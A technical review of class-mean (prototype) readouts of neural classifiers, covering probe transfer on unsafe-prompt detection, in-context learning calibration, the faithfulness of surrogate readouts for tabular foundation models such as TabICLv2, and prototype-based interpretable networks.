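The class-mean method is ahead on three collections and behind on four, and the averages are equal. Its lead on the three hardest collections comes almost entirely from ToxicChat, and without ToxicChat the linear boundaries would have led. The safest reading is that the linear boundary's large advantage on familiar data disappears on unfamiliar data, where the better readout depends on the data.

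Sim and Park also measured how far apart safe and unsafe prompts were at each of the later layers, dividing the gap between their average scores by the spread within each class. For the linear boundary, this separation averaged 2.80 on the training collections and 0.85 on the three hardest held-out ones, a loss of more than two-thirds. For class means, it fell only from 1.05 to 0.96, which left them slightly ahead. Some of the linear boundary's loss may be ordinary overfitting rather than an effect of the changed data.

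### Difference-of-means directions

Projecting onto the line between two class means is common in research on language models. The direction is

$$v=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

and the score of a representation is $v\cdot h$. With the threshold halfway between the means, this is the two-class prototype readout. Researchers often leave the threshold open, which helps when the scores of new data all shift in the same direction. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied the method in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), where the two classes are true and false statements.

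A logistic probe is usually more accurate than a difference-of-means direction on familiar data. Sim and Park combined all layers and measured an AUROC of 0.954 for linear boundaries and 0.911 for difference-of-means directions. A logistic probe at the single best layer reached 0.941, so using every layer didn't make up for the difference-of-means direction being less flexible. The two multi-layer methods transferred equally well to a new collection.

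The formula for the penalised probe helps to explain both results. A strongly penalised logistic probe points along $v$, while a weakly penalised one turns away from $v$ to fit the examples that are hardest to separate. This helps on data like the training set, but it transfers to new data only if the regularities that made those examples separable also hold there. Difference-of-means directions also have a weakness on changed data, because they include every average difference between the two classes. If the unsafe prompts in the training set are longer on average, the direction will partly measure length.

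Researchers also use directions to change what a model does, by adding a multiple of the direction to its representations or removing their component along it. A direction that classifies well isn't necessarily good for this. In the parallel-lines example, the difference of means is (0, 2), and adding it to the point (t, t−1) of class B gives (t, t+1), the corresponding point of class A. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (−1, 1). Adding (−1, 1) to the same point gives (t−1, t), which is also on class A's line but has a different horizontal coordinate. The classifier needs that coordinate to cancel the spread within each class, but the edit doesn't need to change it.

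Marks and Tegmark reported that difference-of-means probes generalise about as well as other probes and identify directions with more influence on the model's output. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in language models depend on a single direction, which they also obtained as a difference of class means. In Sim and Park's comparison, a probe in the style of Arditi and colleagues detected unsafe prompts with an average AUROC of 0.907, below the 0.941 of the best single-layer logistic probe. The direction that controls a behaviour can therefore be a mediocre detector of the inputs that ought to trigger it. This is not so strange, since models don't refuse every unsafe prompt.

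### When class means beat the network's own output

A language model can classify text without a special classification head. The user writes a prompt with a few labeled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and adds an unlabeled review. The model scores every possible next word, and its answer is the label word with the higher score. A word's score is $E\cdot h$, where $E$ is the word's output vector and $h$ is the last layer's representation at the end of the prompt. The boundary between the two answers is therefore perpendicular to $E_{\text{positive}}-E_{\text{negative}}$.

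This direction may not be a good one for sorting film reviews, because the model learned its output vectors by predicting words in every kind of text. Earlier methods for improving such answers, called calibration, rescale or shift the probabilities of the label words, which moves the boundary or turns it within a limited range.

*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) proposes using class means instead. Its method, Hidden Calibration, runs 16 labelled prompts per class through the model, averages the representations of each class, and assigns a new prompt to the class with the nearest mean. The paper tests the method on ten text datasets and six models, from GPT-2 XL with 1.6 billion weights to a version of Llama 2 with 34 billion. It scores the results by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages over the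 classes.

Hidden Calibration scored about 20 per cent higher than the strongest competing method and, in some cases, about twice as high as the model's uncalibrated answers. In tests on one model, OPT-2.7B, Hidden Calibration beat the alternatives with a single labelled prompt per class and improved steadily with more labels. The calibration methods based on label words hardly benefited from more labels, presumably because they have few numbers to adjust.

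Extra labels alone don't explain the improvement. The researchers gave every calibration method the same number of labelled prompts. They also tried class means computed from the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which did worse than class means of the representations. The probabilities are calculated from the representation, so they can't contain information about the input that it lacks, and distances between them may well make the useful information harder to detect.

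To find out why label words do badly, the study projected the representations onto each method's direction and measured how much the classes overlapped. A large overlap means no threshold along that direction can work well. The overlap was much smaller for class means than for label words. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced it further for class means but hardly changed it for label words. The examples evidently helped the model separate the classes, mostly in directions that the label words' vectors miss. GPT-2 XL didn't always benefit from the examples.

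All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and later models that follow instructions better may gain less from the readout. Where the gain is large, though, the readout can't be a faithful description of the model's answers. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time and the readout 80 per cent, they must disagree on at least 20 per cent of cases. The same problem affects any readout that is much more accurate than the head it stands in for, so someone who wants to explain a network's predictions should be wary of such a readout.

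## Does a matching readout show how the network computes its answer?

When a readout agrees with a network, people may conclude that the readout predicts the network's outputs, that inputs lie nearest to the mean of their own class, or that the network itself compares each input with class means. Agreement on new inputs supports the first conclusion, provided that it clearly exceeds what other competent classifiers achieve. The second is supported if the class means classify held-out inputs accurately. Supporting the third requires changing the means inside the network and checking whether its answers change accordingly.

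A prototype readout can agree with the native head on almost every input without showing how the head computes its answer. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, both close to +1 for class A and both close to −1 for class B. The native head uses only the second coordinate, while the prototype readout uses both. The inputs cluster around their class means, and the two rules agree on almost all of them. But if an input's coordinates change from (1, 1) to (−3, 1), the prototype readout switches to B while the head still answers A.

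Biloš and colleagues present their rules as simple descriptions of input-output behaviour, "not claims about internal computation". Their wording is less careful elsewhere. They write that TabICLv2 "pools entire classes into prototypes", and their abstract describes each readout as confirmed by causal intervention.

### The head does not receive the class means

In *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), query rows in the main stack attend only to context rows. A head with one hidden layer of 1,024 units then turns each query row's final vector into ten class scores. The design has no step that averages the context rows of a class and measures a query row's distance to that average.

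In the last block, each query row takes information from the context rows' inputs to that block. The prototype readout instead averages the context rows' outputs from the block, which no later step of the network uses. Replacing these outputs with random numbers would ruin the readout but leave every prediction of the network unchanged. TabICLv2 therefore can't be applying the rule as Biloš and colleagues state it, though it could still compare query rows with class means earlier, inside the attention blocks.

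The head also uses the same weights for every table, so it assigns class 3 to the same region of the representation space whether the table describes wines or patients. A query row that the network labels class 3 must therefore be in that region when it reaches the head. If class 3 representations fall in much the same place in every table, class means from other tables should predict the network's answers about as well as the current table's means do, which is easy to test. The readout would then be detecting a fixed code for each class number rather than a comparison with the labelled rows.

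For tables with more than ten classes, TabICLv2 splits the classes into groups and solves a series of problems with at most ten classes each, so no single comparison covers all the class means.

### Four criteria for a faithful surrogate

Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful if it meets four criteria. The three described earlier are a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's probabilities, an accuracy within three points of the network's, and a kappa of at least 0.8. The fourth is that the rule still matches the network after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

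*Nearest-Prototype Readouts as an Interpretable Account of Neural Classifiers* reports that the prototype readout meets the joint standard on 43 of the 49 datasets. However, that count uses only the correlation and the accuracy gap. It assumes that every dataset passes the intervention test, and the study reports kappa as an average over all the datasets. The count is fairly stable, ranging from 38 to 46 as the correlation threshold moves between 0.80 and 0.90 and the accuracy-gap threshold between one and five points.

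Only the intervention criterion provides evidence about mechanism. For the prototype rule, Biloš and colleagues give the example of replacing all final-layer vectors with class means. But their summary table lists "cross-rule collapse" for this rule, meaning that TabPFNv2's attention vote fails on TabICLv2. That experiment changes the readout but not the network, so it can show that the vote describes TabICLv2 poorly, but not that the network uses class means.

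Even the intervention described in the paper would reveal little. Replacing the context rows' final vectors could not change the predictions, because the head doesn't use those vectors. If the intervention replaced each query row's vector with the nearest class mean, the head would probably assign each mean to its own class. The altered network would then reproduce the prototype readout exactly, and its agreement with the original network would be the already known 92.2 per cent. Replacing each query row's vector with the mean of its true class would give the head the correct answer.

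The test for TabPFNv2's vote is better, but it also differs from the stated criterion, which is whether the match survives when only the tenth block's attention stays intact. The experiment instead made that block's attention uniform, which cut accuracy to about the level of always predicting the most common class. This shows that the network needs that attention, but not that the vote alone is enough. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the late blocks may contribute when there are many classes.

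### How much agreement would occur anyway?

An agreement of 92.2 per cent sounds high, but much simpler rules also agree with TabICLv2 on most queries.

| Rule | Agreement with TabICLv2's native head (%) |
|---|---|
| kNN on the table's raw columns (k = 5) | 81.7 |
| kNN after the first main block (k = 5) | 88.5 |
| Prototype readout after the last block | 92.2 |
| TabPFNv2's native head | 93.4 |
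| kNN after the last block (k = 5) | 93.6 |

A kNN rule that uses nothing from the network already agrees with it on about 82 per cent of queries. The prototype readout agrees on about 92 per cent, which reduces disagreement by a little over half, from 18.3 to 7.8 per cent. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than it would appear if 92 per cent were compared with zero.

Another baseline is the agreement of two classifiers whose errors are unrelated. In a two-class task they agree when both are right or both are wrong. For accuracies $a$ and $b$, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the expected agreement as

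$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

Two independent classifiers that are each 95 per cent accurate would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. For TabICLv2's native head and its prototype readout, with accuracies of 0.864 and 0.854, the same calculation gives 0.738 + 0.020, or about 76 per cent, well below the observed 92 per cent.

The 76 per cent is a rough estimate because it treats 49 datasets as one two-class task. Chance agreement is higher when both rules do well on the same datasets, because averaging the formula over datasets adds twice the covariance of the two accuracies. TabICLv2's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.153 across datasets. If the readout's accuracy is almost perfectly correlated with TabICLv2's, the extra term is about 2 × 0.153² = 0.047, which raises chance agreement to about 80 per cent. Chance agreement would be somewhat lower on datasets with more than two classes, since two wrong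 answers can differ.

This baseline is also easier to beat than it looks. Suppose the features in a table always point to class A, but 14 per cent of the rows belong to class B for reasons the table doesn't record. Any two sensible classifiers will answer A every time. They will be 86 per cent accurate and agree on every row, while the formula predicts 76 per cent agreement. Competent classifiers make many of the same errors because the features of some rows point to the wrong class.

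TabPFNv2 agrees with TabICLv2 slightly more often than the prototype readout does. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because TabPFNv2's native head and the prototype readout are equally accurate, at 0.854. The 6.6 per cent of queries on which the two networks disagree would be more informative, since a description specific to TabICLv2 should match TabICLv2 on most of them. The average agreement doesn't show whether the prototype readout does so. It differs from TabICLv2 on 7.8 per cent of all queries, which could in principle include every query on which the networks disagree.

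Agreement is also weaker evidence when one class dominates, because two rules can then agree often by chance. In ten of the 49 datasets, more than 70 per cent of the rows belong to one class. In a separate run on six larger datasets, the prototype readout agreed with TabICLv2 on about 95 per cent of queries for both a bank-customer dataset and a handwritten-digit dataset, but the digits result is much stronger evidence. In the bank dataset, 88 per cent of the rows belong to one class. If both rules predict that class 88 per cent of the time, chance agreement is 79 per cent and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.79. The digits dataset has ten equally common classes, so chance agreement is 10 per cent and kappa is about 0.95.

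Agreement is noisy on small datasets. The smallest have 150 rows, with only 30 query rows per split, so one changed prediction moves agreement by more than three percentage points. Intervals for kappa also need care, because later work found that Cohen's original approximation was wrong. *Beyond accuracy* uses simulated samples instead of that approximation.

### The same class with very different probabilities

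The prototype readout reproduces TabICLv2's predicted classes much better than its probabilities. Expected calibration error rises from 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.050) to 0.463 (0.404 to 0.522), which is far too large a difference to be chance.

The prototype readout's probabilities are close to uniform. If nearly all of its calibration error is underconfidence, its average confidence is about 0.39 (accuracy of 0.854 minus calibration error of 0.463). Giving every class the same probability on every dataset would produce an average confidence of about 0.35. The readout's log loss, which penalises low probabilities for the true class, is 1.058. That is closer to the score of about 1.20 for equal probabilities than to the native head's 0.303.

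The cause lies in how the readout turns distances into probabilities. With a temperature $T$, the usual formula is

$$p_c=\frac{\exp(-d_c/T)}{\sum_k\exp(-d_k/T)}$$

where $d_c$ is the distance to the mean of class $c$. Biloš and colleagues used the distances as they stood, which amounts to setting $T$ to 1. Like rescaling the representation, changing $T$ alters the confidence but not which mean is nearest, so accuracy, agreement and kappa stay the same.

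Fitting a single temperature would therefore probably remove much of the calibration error, because the readout's probabilities already correlate well with the network's and their main problem is that they span too narrow a range. On TabICLv2, fitting the temperature on context rows could make it too low and the readout overconfident on queries, since context rows carry their own labels through the network and may lie closer to their class means than query rows do. Fitting it on labelled rows passed through the network as queries would avoid this. Different tables may also need different temperatures.

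Fitting a temperature can't remove every mismatch. If two inputs in a two-class task have the same difference in distance, the readout will give both the same probability at any temperature, even if the network's confidence is 60 per cent on one and 99 per cent on the other. The mismatch that remains after fitting would be more informative about mechanism than the 0.463 is, because a network that used this formula to convert distances to class means into probabilities would leave almost no mismatch.

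The kNN readout's calibration error is only 0.115, but its log loss is 2.840, far worse than assigning every class equal probability. A vote among five neighbours gives zero probability to any class that none of them belongs to, and log loss penalises this very heavily when that class is the correct one.

### Tests that perturb the table

Biloš and colleagues also argue from the ways in which the networks fail. If a network acts as though it classified by distance, a change that destroys distances should hurt it. They applied eight perturbations to 24 datasets and compared the three networks with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and with a small neural network (an MLP), both refitted on each perturbed table. Four of the perturbations are most relevant here:

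- Rank warping replaces each value with its rank within its column.
- Hub poisoning changes the labels of the 15 per cent of context rows that are closest on average to the others.
- Centroid injection adds a few rows at the centre of each class with the label of another class.
- Cube-root warping takes the cube root of every value, which changes distances smoothly and keeps the order.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

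| Perturbation | TabICLv2 | TabPFNv2 | Mitra | XGBoost | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank warping | −10.1 (−18.7 to −3.4) | −8.0 (−15.1 to −2.4) | −0.4 (−1.0 to +0.1) | −7.6 (−14.1 to −2.5) | −4.3 (−8.4 to −1.1) |
| Hub poisoning | −3.3 (−4.8 to −1.9) | −3.7 (−5.5 to −2.1) | −2.8 (−4.0 to −1.6) | −4.8 (−6.1 to −3.4) | −2.8 (−4.0 to −1.6) |
| Centroid injection | −0.3 (−1.2 to +0.5) | −0.2 (−0.9 to +0.6) | −0.3 (−0.9 to +0.4) | −0.4 (−0.9 to +0.1) | −0.7 (−1.5 to +0.2) |
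| Cube-root warping | −0.3 (−1.4 to +1.2) | −1.1 (−2.5 to +0.1) | −0.3 (−0.8 to 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | −4.8 (−8.7 to −1.7) |

The argument that the readouts are the source of the damage rests mainly on a comparison with the MLP. Rank warping hurt TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2 about twice as much as it hurt the MLP, whereas smooth warps hurt the MLP more. In a test specified in advance, rank warping and hub poisoning also hurt TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2 more than cube-root warping and centroid injection did (p < 0.001).

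XGBoost's results are the main difficulty for this argument. XGBoost has neither class means nor an attention vote, yet rank warping and hub poisoning are also the two perturbations in the table that lower its accuracy most. TabICLv2 loses its initial lead over XGBoost after rank warping, when both are 78.7 per cent accurate, with a confidence interval for the gap of −6.2 to +4.2 points. On 16 datasets with categorical columns, rank warping lowered TabICLv2's accuracy by 21.0 points, but it also lowered XGBoost's by 14 points and that of LightGBM, another tree method, by 11.

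It is odd that rank warping lowered XGBoost's accuracy at all. A decision tree splits a column at a threshold, so only the order of the values matters, and rank warping preserves that order. Cube-root warping does too, and it left XGBoost's accuracy unchanged. One possible explanation is that the ranks of context and query rows don't match. Suppose a column has four zeros and four ones among eight context rows, and three zeros and a single one among four query rows. If the study ranked the two sets separately and broke ties by row order, the context zeros would get ranks 1 to 4 and the ones 5 to 8. After scaling to the same range, the query zeros would get 2, 4 and 6, so the last of them would look like a one. This is a guess, and Mitra's tiny loss is hard to reconcile with it unless Mitra's preprocessing repairs the mismatch.

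Biloš and colleagues describe both Mitra and TabPFNv2 with an attention vote, but rank warping hurts only TabPFNv2. They attribute the difference to a step in Mitra that converts columns to quantiles before the network processes them. Vulnerability to rank warping therefore seems to depend more on how a model prepares its columns than on which readout describes it.

The small loss from centroid injection might look like evidence against a prototype mechanism, but it isn't. Suppose two classes have $N$ rows each, and each receives $m$ extra rows at the other's centre. The mean of class A moves to

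$$\mu_A+\frac{m}{N+m}(\mu_B-\mu_A)$$

and the mean of class B moves the same distance in the opposite direction. Their midpoint and the direction of the line joining them stay the same, so the boundary doesn't move. A prototype rule applied to the raw columns would lose no accuracy at all.

These perturbations also act on the raw columns, while the prototype readout uses vectors the network produces much later. The readout computes new means for every warped table, and the rule does not imply that those means will be poor. It would be more relevant to measure how often the readout and the native head agree on the warped tables. If agreement stayed high while both lost accuracy, the readout would still describe the network's behaviour, and the damage would have happened in earlier layers. The perturbation tests give little support to a prototype mechanism in particular.

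### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Checking agreement on the warped tables would also show whether the readout still describes the network when the data changes. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) found that a simplified model can match the original almost perfectly on familiar data and still fail to describe it on data of a different kind.

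One study trained two-layer transformers to match brackets in artificial sequences with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. It then simplified the vectors that determine attention in the second layer, either by keeping only their main directions or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a set of cluster centres, which resembles using class means. With only four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On patterns absent from training, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

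A simplified model can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Using it to predict the original's accuracy on deep nesting would therefore have given too high an estimate.

The same thing happened in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce the match. The largest gap came from an attention head that seemed to copy names from earlier in the code. Simplifying this head alone cut agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

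Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The simplification depends on the examples used to build it, and it keeps the features that vary most, which aren't always the ones that matter on new data. Their networks were small and they simplified one component at a time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in TabICLv2. But class means also depend on the examples used to compute them, and the two-coordinate example at the start of this section shows the same kind of divergence for an input far from both means.

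Biloš and colleagues tested one kind of change, table size. On the six larger datasets, average agreement was 92.3 per cent with 1,000 context rows and 92.4 per cent with up to 1,500. This is reassuring, but the range is narrow, since TabICLv2's training included tables of up to 60,000 rows and Qu and colleagues report that it can handle a million.

### Networks whose computation is known

In some small networks, class means really are part of the computation. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) studies a classifier that first computes

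$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$$

from labelled examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and then classifies a query $x$ by the sign of $\hat\mu^\top Wx$, where $W$ is a learned matrix. With equally common classes, $\hat\mu$ is half the difference between the two class means. No readout is needed to discover this, because the researchers wrote the rule into the network.

In other cases different mechanisms can give the same answers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) uses data that follow the nearest-prototype rule exactly. Every point belongs to the class whose hidden vector is nearest. The paper proposes that transformers may learn to classify such points by kernel gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a classifier that scores a query by its similarity to the labelled examples. If similarity is a dot product and the classifier starts with equal probabilities for all $C$ classes, the score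 of class $c$ after one step of size $\eta$ is

$$s_c(x)=\eta\sum_i\Big(\mathbf 1[y_i=c]-\tfrac1C\Big)\,x_i\cdot x=\frac{\eta N}{C}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot x$$

for $N$ examples in equally common classes with overall mean $\mu_G$. If $\mu_G$ is at the origin and the class means have equal lengths, the highest score belongs to the nearest class mean. After one step, then, "compares the query with class means" and "takes a step of gradient descent" describe the same calculation. Further steps generally make the two differ.

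In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) went further than matching outputs. They trained small transformers to classify points from labelled examples, then trained versions that had to work the same way however the features and classes were ordered. This constraint made the weights regular enough to write down as a formula. To check that the constraint had not changed how the networks classified points, they compared the two kinds of network on their predictions, their responses to small changes in the query, and the influence of each labelled example. On 10,000 tasks, the probabilities that the two kinds gave to the correct class, averaged over five training runs, matched with an $R^2$ above 0.98.

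In the formula, each layer moves every labelled example towards a weighted average of the others, with more weight on examples that have similar features or the same label:

$$X_{\ell+1}=X_\ell+\alpha' A_\ell X_\ell,\qquad A_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha X_\ell X_\ell^\top+\gamma Y_\ell Y_\ell^\top\big)$$

Here the rows of $X_\ell$ are the examples' features at layer $\ell$ and the rows of $Y_\ell$ are their label vectors, which change in the same way. When the label term dominates, the weighted average is the class mean. Each layer then adds $\alpha'$ times the mean of its class to each example, so the means grow by a factor of $1+\alpha'$ while the spread around them stays the same. With $\alpha'=0.2$, twelve layers would make the classes about nine times tighter relative to the distances between their means.

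Class means would probably work well as a readout of such a network. But the query starts without a label, so it gathers information from individual examples based on how similar they are to it. Tight classes can form this way without the network ever comparing the query directly with a class mean. These networks had one attention head per layer and no feed-forward parts, so TabICLv2 may not work the same way. In TabICLv2, attention weights are almost unrelated to distances between rows or between labels, with correlations below 0.08 in every main block.

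### An intervention on the class means

Researchers could test the mechanism in TabICLv2 by editing the context rows as they enter a block of the main stack, while leaving the query rows unchanged. One edit would move a class mean, and a matched edit would change the same rows by the same amount without moving the mean.

For the first edit, they add a vector $\delta$ to every context row of class A, which moves the class mean by $\delta$. If the network compares query rows with class means by straight-line distance, they can calculate in advance which queries should change class. In the earlier example, A's mean is at (1, 1), B's mean is at (6, 3), and the query is at (3, 2). Moving class A by (−3, 0) raises the query's squared distance to A's mean from 5 to 26, while its squared distance to B's mean stays at 10, so the query should switch from A to B.

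The matched edit adds $\delta$ to half of the rows of class A and subtracts it from the other half. This leaves the mean unchanged, so the query should stay in A under any rule that uses only the class means, whatever distance the rule uses. Covering other distances is useful because attention works with learned projections of the vectors, where straight-line distance may not be the relevant measure. If the matched edit changed as many answers as the first edit, the network would be using something other than the means.

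Another edit would replace every context row with the mean of its class. All rows of a class would then be identical, so each attention head could only weigh the classes against one another. If the predictions stayed the same, class means would be enough for the remaining blocks. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the network was not trained on such tables. For the same reason, $\delta$ should be no larger than the natural differences between class means from different samples of the same table.

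The choice of block matters as well. Disabling TabICLv2's last block lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points, so most query rows already contain the information required to classify them before they reach it, and editing the context rows there would change little whatever the mechanism. Starting at the first main block is better but still imperfect, because Qu and colleagues add labels to the context rows before the column-embedding stage, and query rows may therefore already carry some class information when they enter the main stack. A complete test would repeat the edits at every block and in the column-embedding stage.

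## What can class means tell a person about a single prediction?

For a single input, the prototype readout gives the nearest class, the runner-up and the gap between them. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the numbers are hard to interpret because a class mean is a list of activations, not an image a person can view. Researchers have tried several ways to make prototypes easier to understand, and in user studies people could often follow the resulting explanations but struggled to use them to spot mistakes.

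### The margin between two classes

The margin of class $a$ over class $b$ is the squared distance from the input to $b$'s mean minus the squared distance to $a$'s mean. It is twice the difference between the two classes' scores in the readout's linear form, which simplifies to

$$\text{margin}_{ab}=2(\mu_a-\mu_b)\cdot\left(h-\frac{\mu_a+\mu_b}{2}\right)$$

The margin is positive when $a$'s mean is nearer. Because a dot product is a sum over coordinates, the margin splits into one term per coordinate. In the example from the first section, class A has its mean at (1, 1), class B has its mean at (6, 3), and the input is at (3, 2). Suppose we add a class C with its mean at (2, 6).

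| Comparison | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| A over C | −3 | +15 | 12 |

The readout picks A, and B is the next closest class. Only the first coordinate favours A over B, because the input's second coordinate, 2, is halfway between their means' values of 1 and 3. Between A and C, the first coordinate slightly favours C, but the second favours A by more.

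A margin of 5 means little by itself, since multiplying every representation by ten would turn it into 500. Dividing by $2\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert$ gives the distance to the boundary, which is 0.46 for B and 1.18 for C. A more useful check is how often the readout was right, and how often it agreed with the native head, on held-out inputs with similar margins. When the readout and the native head disagree, the margin explains only the readout's answer.

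The split by coordinate is less robust than the margin. Rotating the example by 45 degrees leaves every distance unchanged, so A's margin over B is still 5, but its two terms change from 5 and 0 to 3.5 and 1.5. The terms are worth reporting only if the coordinates mean something to the reader. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 coordinates, and ordinary training does not ensure that each one has a meaning a person would recognise.

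Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, built a network in which each part of the sum corresponds to a physical variable, such as temperature or wind. Its inputs are maps with a separate channel for each variable. The network processes each channel separately, compares it with prototypes for that channel, and adds up the weighted similarities, so a scientist can see how much each variable contributed to a prediction. Its accuracy was comparable to that of standard networks. However, because each class score is a sum over variables, the network can't represent a class that depends on a combination of them, as the classes in the XOR layout do.

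### Making a class mean legible

A class mean may not correspond to any real input. If half the pictures in a class show cars from the front and half from the side, the mean may lie between the two groups, where there are no pictures. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about prototypical networks, whose training does not push the averages to resemble real observations.

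The easiest remedy is to show training examples, but it isn't obvious which ones. In the small example, the labelled example nearest to the input is B's point at (4, 2), although the readout predicts A. Showing the example nearest to A's mean avoids this contradiction, but that example may look nothing like the input. In fact, no small set of examples determines the prediction, because

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2-\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\lVert h_i-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

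The squared distance to a class mean is the average squared distance to the examples in that class, minus the class's spread. For A this is 7.67 − 2.67 = 5, and for B it is 14 − 4 = 10. Every example in a class has the same weight in the average, so the few that a person sees can only illustrate the prediction.

Examples near the boundary may illustrate it best. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites research from 2004 in which such examples often gave more insight than those chosen only for their closeness to the input. The margin formula can be used to find them easily, by selecting examples of either class with margins close to zero. The same paper warns that explanations by example often assume some familiarity with the subject. For instance, someone who can't read a script may be unable to tell whether two of its characters are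 the same.

A decoder, a second network that maps representations back to images, can also turn the mean into a picture. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, report that ProtoVAE, a model with decoded prototypes, does well on handwritten digits but often gives blurry pictures on CIFAR-10. *ProDG* (2026) generates prototype images for existing networks. Even a sharp generated image may misrepresent the prototype, because the generator may add details that the prototype doesn't contain.

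Naming the closest rival class takes less work than either method and suits any kind of data. "Leopard, narrowly ahead of jaguar" is informative to anyone who knows the animals, and in vision networks the closest rival is often a class that looks similar. But a reader can't tell from the names why leopard came out ahead.

Tables are the hardest case for explaining a prediction with prototypes. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that people can take in a picture at a glance but have to read a 500-column row one value at a time, which soon exceeds working memory. They propose prototypes that cover only a few related columns, but acknowledge that nobody has yet made this work well for tables. They rely partly on a user study in which people preferred explanations by example for images, text and audio, and it is unclear whether that preference carries over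 to tables.

### Networks with built-in prototypes

Li and colleagues trained their network to learn realistic prototypes. It compresses an image into a short vector, measures the vector's squared distance to each of $m$ learned prototypes, and computes class scores as weighted sums of these distances. With one prototype per class and a fixed weight of −1 between each prototype and its class, the network applies exactly the nearest-prototype rule. A decoder turns the prototypes into images.

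Besides the usual classification loss and a penalty for poor reconstructions, training uses two terms that concern the prototypes $p_j$:

$$R_1=\frac1m\sum_j\min_i\lVert p_j-h_i\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac1n\sum_i\min_j\lVert h_i-p_j\rVert^2$$

$R_1$ pulls every prototype towards some training example, and $R_2$ pulls every training example towards some prototype. When Li and colleagues removed $R_1$ from a network that recognised the viewing angle of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images. Class means have no equivalent of $R_1$, so they may well not decode into realistic images either.

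Using prototypes lowered accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, the network scored 99.22 per cent, compared with 99.24 for a version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes. On the cars, it scored 93.5 per cent against 94.2, a difference of one picture in a test set of 154. These are easy tasks, however, and even here a prototype's picture could mislead. One MNIST prototype looked like a 2, but the network gave it more weight in classifying images as 7s or 8s.

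Whole-image prototypes suit centred digits better than photographs of birds in different poses. ProtoPNet, introduced in 2019, compares parts of images instead. It computes a vector $z_k$ for each patch of the image and scores its similarity to a prototype $p$ by

$$s(z_k,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z_k-p\rVert+1}{\lVert z_k-p\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. It keeps the highest score for each prototype, and a final layer adds up the weighted scores for each class. During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. The user can then see that patch next to the matching part of the new image, as an explanation of the form "this looks like that".

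Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, compared ProtoPNet with ordinary classifiers on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species. Across seven underlying networks, ProtoPNet averaged 74.3 per cent and the ordinary classifiers 76.3, although ProtoPNet did better on two of the seven. Their own version, whose prototype parts can shift position, averaged 79.2 per cent and beat the ordinary classifier every time. A classifier can therefore use prototypes without losing accuracy. A version whose parts stayed fixed did almost as well, so most of the gain came from other changes. Donnelly and colleagues also found that some prototype parts differed in meaning from the image parts that their network scored as similar.

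### Predictions as weighted averages of examples

In February 2026, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, introduced KernelICL, which does without prototypes. It replaces the final layer of TabICL with a weighted average of the training labels. In a task with labels 0 and 1, the predicted probability of class 1 is

$$\hat p=\sum_i w_i y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(-\gamma\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2)}{\sum_j\exp(-\gamma\lVert h-h_j\rVert^2)}$$

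where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Other versions use dot products or give equal weight to the $k$ nearest rows. KernelICL passes the labelled rows through the network a second time as queries, which avoids the mismatch between labelled and unlabelled rows that probably hurts class means in TabPFNv2.

KernelICL includes something close to the prototype readout as a limiting case. When $\gamma$ is very small, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2)$ is close to $1-\gamma\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2$. By the identity for squared distances above, the total weight of class $c$ is then proportional to

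$$N_c\left(1-\gamma\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2-\gamma V_c\right)$$

where $V_c$ is the average squared distance of the class's examples from their mean. If the classes are equally large and equally spread, the class with the nearest mean has the most weight. When $\gamma$ is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest row, as in a 1-NN readout.

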